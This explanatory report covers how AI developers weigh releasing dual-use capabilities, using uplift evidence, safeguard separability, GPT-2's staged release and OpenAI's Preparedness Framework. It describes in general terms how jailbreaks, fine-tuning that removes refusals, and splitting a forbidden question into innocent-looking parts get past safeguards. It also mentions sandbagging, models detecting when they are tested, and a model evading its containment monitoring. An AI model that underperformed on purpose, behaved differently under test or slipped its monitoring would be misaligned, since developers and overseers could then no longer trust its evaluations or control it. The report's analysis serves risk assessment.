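# How AI developers decide whether to release dual-use capabilities: separating capability from safeguards and judging the worst case

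## The questions a release decision has to answer

A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that serves both legitimate and seriously harmful purposes. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, look for these capabilities before releasing a new model, and what they find affects whether they release it, to whom and in what form. A release can be a chat product open to anyone, access for a list of vetted customers, or a file that people download and run themselves. These forms differ in who gets the capability and which safeguards come with it. A safeguard is any measure that keeps people from misusing a capability, such as trained refusals, automatic filters, account monitoring or limits on access.

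The first example is computer security. A model that can find a flaw in a large body of code is useful both to the company that wrote the code, which can repair it, and to an intruder, who can exploit it before it is repaired. Both do the same work until they find the flaw. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023. Two years later, the best models completed half of them on average. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which usually requires ten years of experience. These results cover only models released by October 2025, so they are a minimum for later ones.

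The second example is laboratory work with viruses. Experiments fail for reasons that an experienced virologist recognises and a beginner does not. A model that can supply the missing advice helps vaccine researchers as well as anyone trying to grow a pathogen. The institute found that non-experts who used leading models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with a group that had only the internet. A feasible protocol is still some way from a finished experiment, but the institute also reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), every model tested scored above the human-expert reference on a test of practical knowledge about pathogens, though the experts had answered only subsets of the questions.

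A filter that looks only at the words of a request cannot tell good uses from bad ones. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes a wide grey zone in which the same answer is harmless or harmful depending on who asked and why. Wherever the developer draws the line, the filter will refuse some legitimate users and help some adversaries.

A developer with such a model has to answer six questions. Most have a counterpart in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

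1. What can the model do with its safeguards off?
2. Who could misuse it, and how?
3. Which safeguards stand in the way?
4. Can an adversary separate those safeguards from the capability?
5. What risk remains?
6. What does withholding the model cost?

### Capability, and the people who might misuse it

When a finished product refuses a dangerous request, the tester learns little about what the model can do. Developers therefore run safeguards-off evaluations, which test the capabilities of a version of the model that almost never refuses, with its outer filters disabled. NIST's definition of a dual-use foundation model likewise covers models with dangerous abilities even if users only receive them with technical safeguards attached.

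Even with its refusals removed, a model can fail a test because it lacks the right tools or instructions. Testers therefore also have to draw out its full ability through tools, prompting or further training, which is called elicitation. Elicitation can change the result considerably. The UK AI Security Institute raised one leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points after two weeks of work on the software surrounding the model. NIST advises evaluators to ask how much more effort a real attacker could put in and to allow for the difference.

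Test scores can understate or overstate a model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment notes that a model may also score too well because its training data included similar tasks.

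NIST asks developers to write threat profiles before training begins, to connect a model's abilities with specific harms. Each profile names a malicious task, an actor, how the actor would use the model, and how that use would lead to harm. One ability can need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a state would use automated flaw-finding differently. For chemistry and biology, NIST's illustrative non-state actors are an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with doctoral-level expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little funding or expertise. The profiles also help show what an actor would need beyond the model. Serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and controls on physical materials may matter more than the quality of the advice an actor gets. The developer can then use the profiles to work out the worst-case deployment, which is the most harmful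 use a realistic adversary could make of the model in the form the developer releases it.

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an experiment that would measure it directly. Researchers would ask capable people with some time and money but no relevant expertise to produce and release a particular weapon. Half would get the model, and the other half would get the same equipment, search engines and textbooks without it. Because nobody can run this trial, evaluators approximate it with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material or, more often, with written questions.

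The cheap tests are designed to be easier than the real task. A model that fails them probably cannot do the real task, but passing them does not show that it can. Once models routinely pass them, the developer has to pay for slower, more realistic trials or release the model without knowing whether it can do the real task.

### Two senses of separation

Some safeguards are part of the model itself, mainly the refusals that developers train into it. Others work from outside, such as misuse classifiers, which are separate models that check requests, outputs or the main model's internal activity and block what looks like misuse. Developers also use measures aimed at people, such as identity checks and account bans.

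"Separating" capability from safeguards can mean two things here, and an argument about release goes wrong if it slides from one to the other.

In the analytical sense, separating capability from safeguards means measuring each on its own. The developer tests the capability with the safeguards off, tests the safeguards by attacking them, and combines the results. NIST suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside the finished product. A test of the finished product alone cannot distinguish a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge from one that has it but refused to answer. The difference matters because an attacker who gets past the refusal benefits only if the model has the knowledge.

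In the technical sense, separability is how easily an adversary can remove or avoid a safeguard while keeping the capability intact. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives two reasons why trained refusals are weak in this respect. Users can find jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves, can also undo the refusal training altogether.

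The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across many kinds of malicious request, in every system it had tested by late 2025. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. On this evidence, evaluating a model with its safeguards off gives a roughly accurate estimate of what an attacker could get from it. The estimate would be too high if jailbreaks made the answers much worse.

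A developer can always assess a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards, because it has the model. Whether an adversary can actually remove the safeguards depends on what they are and how the model is released. Filtering the training data is an awkward case because it tries to keep the model from learning dangerous material, so there is no separate safeguard to remove. An adversary would have to teach the model what it lacks. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open protein models but did not necessarily withstand further training.

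### Four forms of release, and theft

A public API lets customers send requests to a model that runs on the developer's own computers. An attacker using the API can also only send requests, and the developer can monitor the traffic, fix weaknesses and close accounts. Even so, some systems' safeguards are much harder to defeat than others. The institute's experts tested two systems released six months apart, and needed ten minutes to break one's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the other's.

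Trusted access means giving vetted users a version of the model with fewer restrictions than the public gets. Wybitul proposes a scheme in which a classifier assigns each output to a risk category, and the system releases the output only if the user's verified credentials fit that category. The proposal is conceptual and leaves open which checks would be good enough. Vetting replaces some of the protection that refusals otherwise provide, so an adversary has a reason to attack the vetting instead, by claiming a false affiliation or using a stolen account.

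A fine-tuning service lets customers train a hosted model further on their own data. NIST warns that this can make the model refuse dangerous requests less often. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's trained protections. But the altered model stays on the developer's machines, where the developer can inspect it or shut it down.

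An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Whoever runs it can leave out the external filters and train away its refusals at little cost. The same paper cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an early open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Analyses cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found numerous open-weight models that users had retrained for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Such releases also have "no undo button" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026), since the developer cannot take the model back.

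Theft of the weights is a fifth route. It can turn any of the hosted forms into something close to an open release, because the thief has what a downloader would have, though at first only one group has it. NIST advises developers to wait until the risk of theft, including theft by insiders, is low enough before developing a model that relies on secrecy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eleven contained commitments on securing weights.

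| Route to the model | How separable are the safeguards? | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public API with classifiers | Least separable when well defended: the attacker must get past refusals and classifiers from outside. Quality varies widely. | Yes. The developer can patch, ban users or withdraw the model, but cannot recall answers already given. |
| Trusted access | Fewer restrictions remain to defeat. Protection rests largely on vetting and monitoring. | Yes. The developer can revoke access, with the same limit on past answers. |
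| Fine-tuning service | More separable: customers' training can wear down refusals. Outer filters can stay in place. | Mostly. The developer can close the service and delete altered models. |
| Open weights | Highly separable: users can train away refusals and leave out external filters. | No. Copies stay in circulation. |
| Stolen weights | As separable as open weights, for whoever holds the copy. | No. The developer can only limit further theft, and may not learn of the first. |

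### What risk remains: an illustration

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A deliberately simple model shows how it depends on the answers so far. The formula and its numbers are an illustration and estimate no real system:

added successes per year = N × (s1 − s0) × b

N is the number of would-be misusers. Each has a chance s0 of succeeding in a year without the model, and s1 with the unsafeguarded model. The uplift is s1 − s0, which the idealised trial would measure. The share who get past the safeguards is b, which testers try to estimate by attacking the safeguards. The rest use other tools, and their chance of success remains s0.

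Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt misuse (N), and 0.1% of them would succeed without the model (s0) and 0.5% with it (s1). Without the model, one person a year succeeds. If 5% get past the safeguards, the model adds 1,000 × 0.004 × 0.05 = 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. If everyone gets past them, as would be roughly true of open weights, the same capability adds four successes a year.

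Safeguards that are good enough for one model may be inadequate for its successor. If s1 rises to 4.1% and b stays at 5%, the added successes increase from 0.2 to 2 a year. To bring them back to 0.2, the developer would have to cut b to 0.5%.

The baseline matters just as much. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. Suppose a rival's open-weight model has already raised s0 to 0.4%. Publishing the new model's weights then adds 1 success a year instead of 4. That describes the single release fairly, but if four developers each add 0.1 percentage points and measure against the release before theirs, together they add 4 successes a year, even though each reports adding only 1. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, measures its "High" biological and chemical threshold against the tools available in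 2021.

The model leaves out several things. It treats b as a constant, but attackers adapt, and once one person finds a jailbreak, many others can copy it until the developer fixes the weakness, if the developer still can. It also gives every misuser the same chances, although people who can defeat safeguards may well be more skilled than the rest and gain more or less from the model than average. N may grow as more people learn that a model is useful. Bypassing the safeguards is also rarely all or nothing, since an adversary can split a forbidden question into several that look innocent.

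The calculation also omits severity, although 0.2 successes a year is much worse if each one causes an epidemic than if each one defaces a website. It omits the benefits to defenders as well. If defenders use the same model to repair software, both s0 and s1 fall, and a release could in principle reduce the total number of successful attacks.

Nobody knows N with any confidence, and b is an estimate from a limited number of attacks. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk it anticipates in the real world, where attackers keep learning. It suggests a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on NIST's first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues argue that the decision to deploy should not depend on comparing such risk estimates with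 a fixed limit. They want the guidance to allow for capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison had them. With such a threshold, the developer doesn't have to guess N, but someone still has to judge whether the stronger safeguards are strong enough.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that developers of the most capable models make that judgement in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use is essential because an argument that relies on classifiers and account bans may be sound when a model is offered through an API but fail when the same model is released for download.

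### What withholding costs

Withholding a model also harms people, such as the software maintainer who does not find a flaw or the laboratory that repeats a failed experiment. NIST tells developers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of their mitigations, quantitatively where possible, but its main guidelines offer no method for measuring the help that legitimate users lose. Developers therefore tend to have test results for the risks of releasing a model but not for the harms of withholding it.

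The comparison also depends on time, because holding a model back delays misuse more than it prevents it. The UK AI Security Institute, citing outside data, put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months in 2025, and it expects a given level of capability to become cheaper to reproduce. The institute calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders know of a capability and when malicious actors can readily use it.

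The value of the buffer depends on how defenders use it. NIST mentions releasing a model first to a limited audience, such as security professionals who can fix bugs, and widening access later. If a developer withholds a flaw-finding model from everyone, defenders can't use it, and the flaws it could have helped them fix may still be there if a comparable open model appears six months later.

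## GPT-2 in 2019: releasing a model in stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it, although AI researchers then usually shared their trained models. OpenAI had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, it could write a page or more of mostly coherent prose. OpenAI estimated in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that about half of the model's attempts on familiar topics, such as Brexit, were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

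OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest of four versions of the model, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. The company wrote that it was not sure the decision was right and that some other researchers could reproduce its work. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such models might do.

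In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, it adopted what it called "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects in between. The full model came out on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019).

| 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
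| February | 124 million parameters (first given as 117 million) | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | Sample texts from all four versions, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First report on social impacts, and a model-sharing agreement for others to reuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

### Access as the only safeguard

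GPT-2 continued whatever text it received. OpenAI had not trained it to refuse anything, and no classifier checked its output, so testers had nothing to switch off before measuring what it could do. The only safeguard was OpenAI's control over who had the larger versions. It would fail if somebody leaked the weights or another group trained an equivalent model.

OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Under the terms summarised in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), partners could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and get its approval before publishing, which OpenAI could refuse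 only on safety grounds. Each additional partner could add evidence but also raised the chance of a leak.

In the public stages, by contrast, anyone could download each version without conditions, and each new version was more capable than the last. The plan assumed that larger versions would be easier to misuse, and that experience with a small version would help predict problems with the next. The second assumption is weaker, because a model too incoherent to be worth misusing gives little indication of what people will do with a better one.

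### The evidence gathered between stages

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed text written by GPT-2. In their first experiment, they had the model continue a *New York Times* story about North Korea and chose the most readable results, as a human propagandist might. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) reports that 125 people read each version of the story. In August 2019, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group had found the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones.

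The follow-up used no human editor. Each model generated 300 stories from the first sentence of a single article, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, though the full model's best stories scored higher. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

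In November, OpenAI gave the full model's small gain over the 774-million version as a reason for releasing it. But OpenAI had published the 774-million version only three months earlier. The gain was 0.19 points over that version and 0.84 points over the 355-million version. This is the moving-baseline problem from the previous section, within one company's releases. The ratings also covered one news topic, and they measured whether people believed a story, which is not the same as measuring harm.

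The other defence was detecting synthetic text. OpenAI's simple detector distinguished GPT-2's output from real web text with 88% accuracy for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector released in November reached about 95% on the full model. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%, because when synthetic posts are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, 10,000 of them synthetic, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 synthetic posts but wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of its alarms are false. OpenAI concluded that platforms would also need human judgement and metadata, such as how fast an account writes.

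The Middlebury researchers came closest to testing the worst case. They trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist. Keyword and topic analysis showed that the retrained models' output mostly matched the ideology of their sources. In a small sample, the detector built into Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, was much worse at catching GPT-2's output after this training. But the detector rarely mislabelled human writing, so even a few positive results from one account could justify suspicion. The study showed that an extremist group could make propaganda this way, but it did not measure uplift because it did not compare the model with a human propagandist.

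OpenAI had not set a score in advance that would stop the next release. In its August post announcing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that the credibility results made it more cautious about releasing language models. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that weighing harms and benefits before publication had been difficult, and called for better frameworks.

### Replication

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most kept their versions private. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, published their replication. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had donated, and reported results similar to the original's on most datasets. They also published a reconstruction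 of the training data that OpenAI had withheld. In 2023 people were still downloading this dataset close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had trained his own version of GPT-2 that spring. He estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that it had taken him 200 hours and €600 to €800, on top of computing time that Google gave him. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but held it back after discussions with other researchers. He judged it weaker than OpenAI's, but reasoned in his *Addendum* that others could still use it as a shortcut to a better model.

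The replications showed that anyone with some skill and access to a large amount of computing could get the capability without the safeguard. The safeguard still held for the six months between the announcement and the Brown release, partly because some people who could have published chose not to.

### Publicity stunt or precedent

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, described the early academic reaction as largely negative in Howard (2019), *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. By his account, critics complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. In posts collected by Packt Hub, the researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility, and Mark Riedl argued that secrecy inflated the model's reputation and prevented anyone from checking it.

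The Brown students argued more specifically for publishing, saying that many people could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed large language models because they were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI's tests weaken the second point. Its best detector was based on RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text, and did better than one based on a GPT-2 of similar size. Training the detector required samples of GPT-2's writing, but OpenAI had been publishing those since May without the full model's weights.

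OpenAI's defenders relied less on the danger of GPT-2 itself. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, argued that AI research could continue sustainably only if developers considered how people would misuse what they released. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staging was of little use because the work was so easy to replicate, but she saw value in the precedent, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Others valued the time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The paper calls for a neutral third party to choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering result.

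When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no sign that they were building anything. Those people showed little technical understanding, and their interest had faded by mid-May. This is reasonable evidence that amateurs were not rushing to use the smaller versions for spam or propaganda.

The low level of misuse observed in those months is much weaker evidence about skilled groups. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Readers and detectors are also least likely to notice the most convincing fakes. Nor does the low level of observed misuse show whether withholding the model was necessary. There would have been little misuse if the model was never very dangerous or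 if the delay worked, and nobody can observe what an immediate release would have done.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later said that people can foresee a risk correctly but still have little chance of predicting when it will happen, so imagined future harms are a poor basis for present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024, *3rd June 2024*).

### When publication helps attackers more

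In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) started from the GPT-2 dispute and asked whether publishing a piece of research would, on balance, increase or reduce deliberate harm from it. They left out accidents and the wider benefits of open science, so research that would increase deliberate harm may still be worth publishing.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the research but not to produce it themselves. Who benefits also depends on what the developer publishes, since an idea helps experts, while finished weights help people who could not afford the training. A state might have rebuilt GPT-2 without help, but the weights could still have been useful to a spammer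 who did not have $50,000 for computing.

Researchers often add that if they don't publish, somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Their rule prevents developers from each justifying a release on the grounds that the next one would publish anyway. But a single developer cannot make its rivals follow the rule, and if they publish regardless, withholding only delays access to the capability. OpenAI had to decide without knowing how long that delay would be, because it was largely unable to find out how far other groups had progressed.

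Publication helps defenders if it leads to an effective remedy that people can easily adopt. In computer security it often does, because a company can usually repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to its users automatically. Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute drew on that field. OpenAI called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and Gokaslan objected that security researchers typically wait only about a month before publishing.

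Shevlane and Dafoe thought the analogy with disclosing software flaws was misleading, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. They cited criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People would lose a useful habit if they stopped recognising each other by voice. Readers who learn to distrust fake text may likewise come to distrust true reports. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosing software flaws does. By their reasoning, though, the balance depends on the capability, and a model that finds software flaws at least gives defenders something they can repair.

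### Six levels of release

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, had moved to the AI company Hugging Face when she set out the choices more generally. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases it in steps.
3. Hosted: people use it through a simple interface on the developer's servers.
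4. Cloud or API: customers can query it from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune it.
5. Downloadable: people can run the model themselves, but some components, such as the training data, stay private.
6. Fully open: every component is available.

More openness makes outside research and auditing easier and spreads power beyond a few large companies, but it also makes misuse harder to control.

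The staged level fits awkwardly with the others because it describes how access to a model changes over time, while they describe how much access is available at a given time. Solaiman classes GPT-2 as staged because of its original release, but says it might now count as downloadable. Later developers could also stage access to a single model by hosting it before publishing the weights. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

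Solaiman found that restricted releases of language models became more common after GPT-2, particularly for powerful models from large companies. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API. According to The Decoder, developers came to usually address misuse by adding safeguards and then releasing the model, until Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in 2026.

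## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: one report on capability, another on safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages without deciding in advance what result would stop the next stage. It first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 to try to settle such questions before a model is ready. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the capabilities OpenAI tests for, the levels at which stronger safeguards become mandatory, and the people who judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

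OpenAI presents the evidence for a release in two documents. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do, and the Safeguards Report covers what would keep that ability from causing severe harm. OpenAI notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar arrangement. OpenAI previously checked safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now calls flawed.

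### Which capabilities OpenAI tracks

By severe harm OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. It leaves lesser harms to its other policies. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and regular tests, if the risk from it meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
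2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: there is a plausible scenario in which the harm reaches the scale defined above.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without advanced AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

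Version 2 has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion, which it now handles through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It expects nuclear risks to be especially severe, but it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of Research Categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Under the second criterion, tracking therefore depends partly on the state of testing, and a danger that nobody can yet measure gets research and some interim precautions but no threshold.

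Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases existing risks. A model that reaches Critical creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm, with no ready precedent.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Compared with the tools of 2021, the model gives meaningful help to people with only a basic technical background, enabling them to create a known threat. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. |
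| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. | Without human intervention, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. |
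| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development, and have sufficient safeguards against misuse before external release. | Have sufficient safeguards during development too. Until OpenAI has specified what those are, halt further development. |

Before widely using a model rated High in cybersecurity inside the company, OpenAI must also put in place safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own. OpenAI is concerned that a model able to break into computer systems might also get around the monitoring meant to contain it.

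The High threshold for biology depends on how far a model can take a near-beginner, while the first route to the Critical threshold depends on what the model newly enables an expert to do. A model could pass a virology exam and still fall below the High threshold if beginners could not turn its answers into laboratory work.

### The Capabilities Report: imitating an adversary

OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. Changing how a model is released, such as publishing the weights of a hosted model or letting customers fine-tune it, can also require a new assessment.

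The tests are meant to approximate everything the adversary in the threat model could get out of the release. OpenAI lists four ways of doing this:

- Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, which may mean training a separate variant.
- They run it at its highest-capability settings.
- They give it the best available scaffolding, meaning the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task.
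- If the company plans to release the weights, they may also fine-tune the model.

OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Elicitation techniques keep improving after a release, and thousands of users may find a method that a small test team missed. The company says it watches for new techniques and repeats its tests as needed. If the model's weights have been published, such a discovery would come too late to change the release.

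A model might also underperform on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI's testers would then look for a way to overcome this, or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true capability.

The testing has two levels. Every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations", and OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that a threshold may be near. Slower "deep dives" check whether those scores are reliable, and can include attacks on the model by human experts, consultations or laboratory studies. In biology, the tests cover the stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to releasing the agent, and include how well the model troubleshoots laboratory work.

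The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. It considers both the scores and how sound the tests were.

Treating results as a lower bound matters most when the evidence is unclear. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document about its legal duties, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This rule reduces the chance of missing a danger but makes unnecessary safeguards more likely. Without it, a developer could avoid safeguards by testing its models badly.

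### The Safeguards Report: three claims about malicious users

Once a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI lists the plausible ways its planned release could lead to severe harm. For each one, it chooses safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and the level of performance they must reach. The Safeguards Report contains this analysis, an assessment of the remaining risk, and any notable limits of the evidence. OpenAI makes separate arguments about models that cause harm on their own. For safeguards against malicious users, at least one of three claims must hold for each plausible route to harm.

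| Claim | Possible safeguards | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: users cannot draw out the capability. | Refusal training, filtered training data, removal of dangerous knowledge, resistance to jailbreaks | How often expert and automated attacks succeed for a given amount of resources; jailbreaks seen in real use; bounties and benchmarks |
| Usage monitoring: if the model does help, OpenAI stops the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. | Misuse classifiers, human investigators, account bans, contact with law enforcement | The share of misuse that monitors catch, and their false alarms; response times; time taken to fix a known jailbreak; how many accounts testers can open undetected |
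| Trust-based access: the people who get access will not use it for severe harm. | Identity checks, established customer relationships, rate limits, stricter conditions on fine-tuning and weights | Gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring for abuse |

The claims can support one another. If refusals stop 90% of would-be misusers and monitoring catches three-quarters of the rest in time, only 2.5% get useful help. But multiplying these figures assumes that people who get past the refusals are as easy to catch as anyone else. They are probably better than average at disguising what they want, so testers would have to measure how well monitoring catches people who have already got past the refusals.

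Robustness is the easiest claim to test before release, because the developer can pay people to attack the model. Monitoring depends partly on staff and response times, which the developer can fully test only in real use. Trust-based access has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI lists only one kind, a gradual release with monitoring, which produces evidence about users only after they have the capability. An identity check may show who a user is, but it is much weaker evidence of what they will do.

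Usage monitoring and trust-based access are mostly unavailable once a model's weights are open, so the developer would have to rely on robustness measures that survive further training by an adversary. Because refusal training does not survive it, the main remaining candidate on OpenAI's list is removing dangerous knowledge from the model or its training data.

OpenAI publishes no figures for these claims. It says that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk and that each has its own efficacy threshold, but not how many attacks may succeed or how quickly monitors must respond. The appropriate figures probably differ between releases, but unless OpenAI publishes them with each model, outsiders can check only whether it followed its procedure, not whether the procedure was strict enough.

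### Three findings and a final decision

The SAG then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient for the proposed release. It considers the model's capability, the associated risks, the strength of the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. It can reach three findings:

1. The safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it recommends deployment.
2. It needs further evaluation of the safeguards.
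3. The safeguards are insufficient, and it recommends different conditions of release or better safeguards.

The third finding leads to a revised proposal, such as releasing only to vetted customers. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

These findings are advisory. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can reject the advice or accept the residual risk. OpenAI specifies that leadership can also decide without the SAG, so that the group cannot block a release by delaying. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. The main formal check is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation.

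Version 2 provides for outside testing only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. In November 2026 the company announced that staff from four AI safety organisations would also become "embedded assessors". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers complained that this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to employees matters because OpenAI's process relies on two internal reports,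 and employees can point to problems that neither report mentions.

### When a rival releases a model without safeguards

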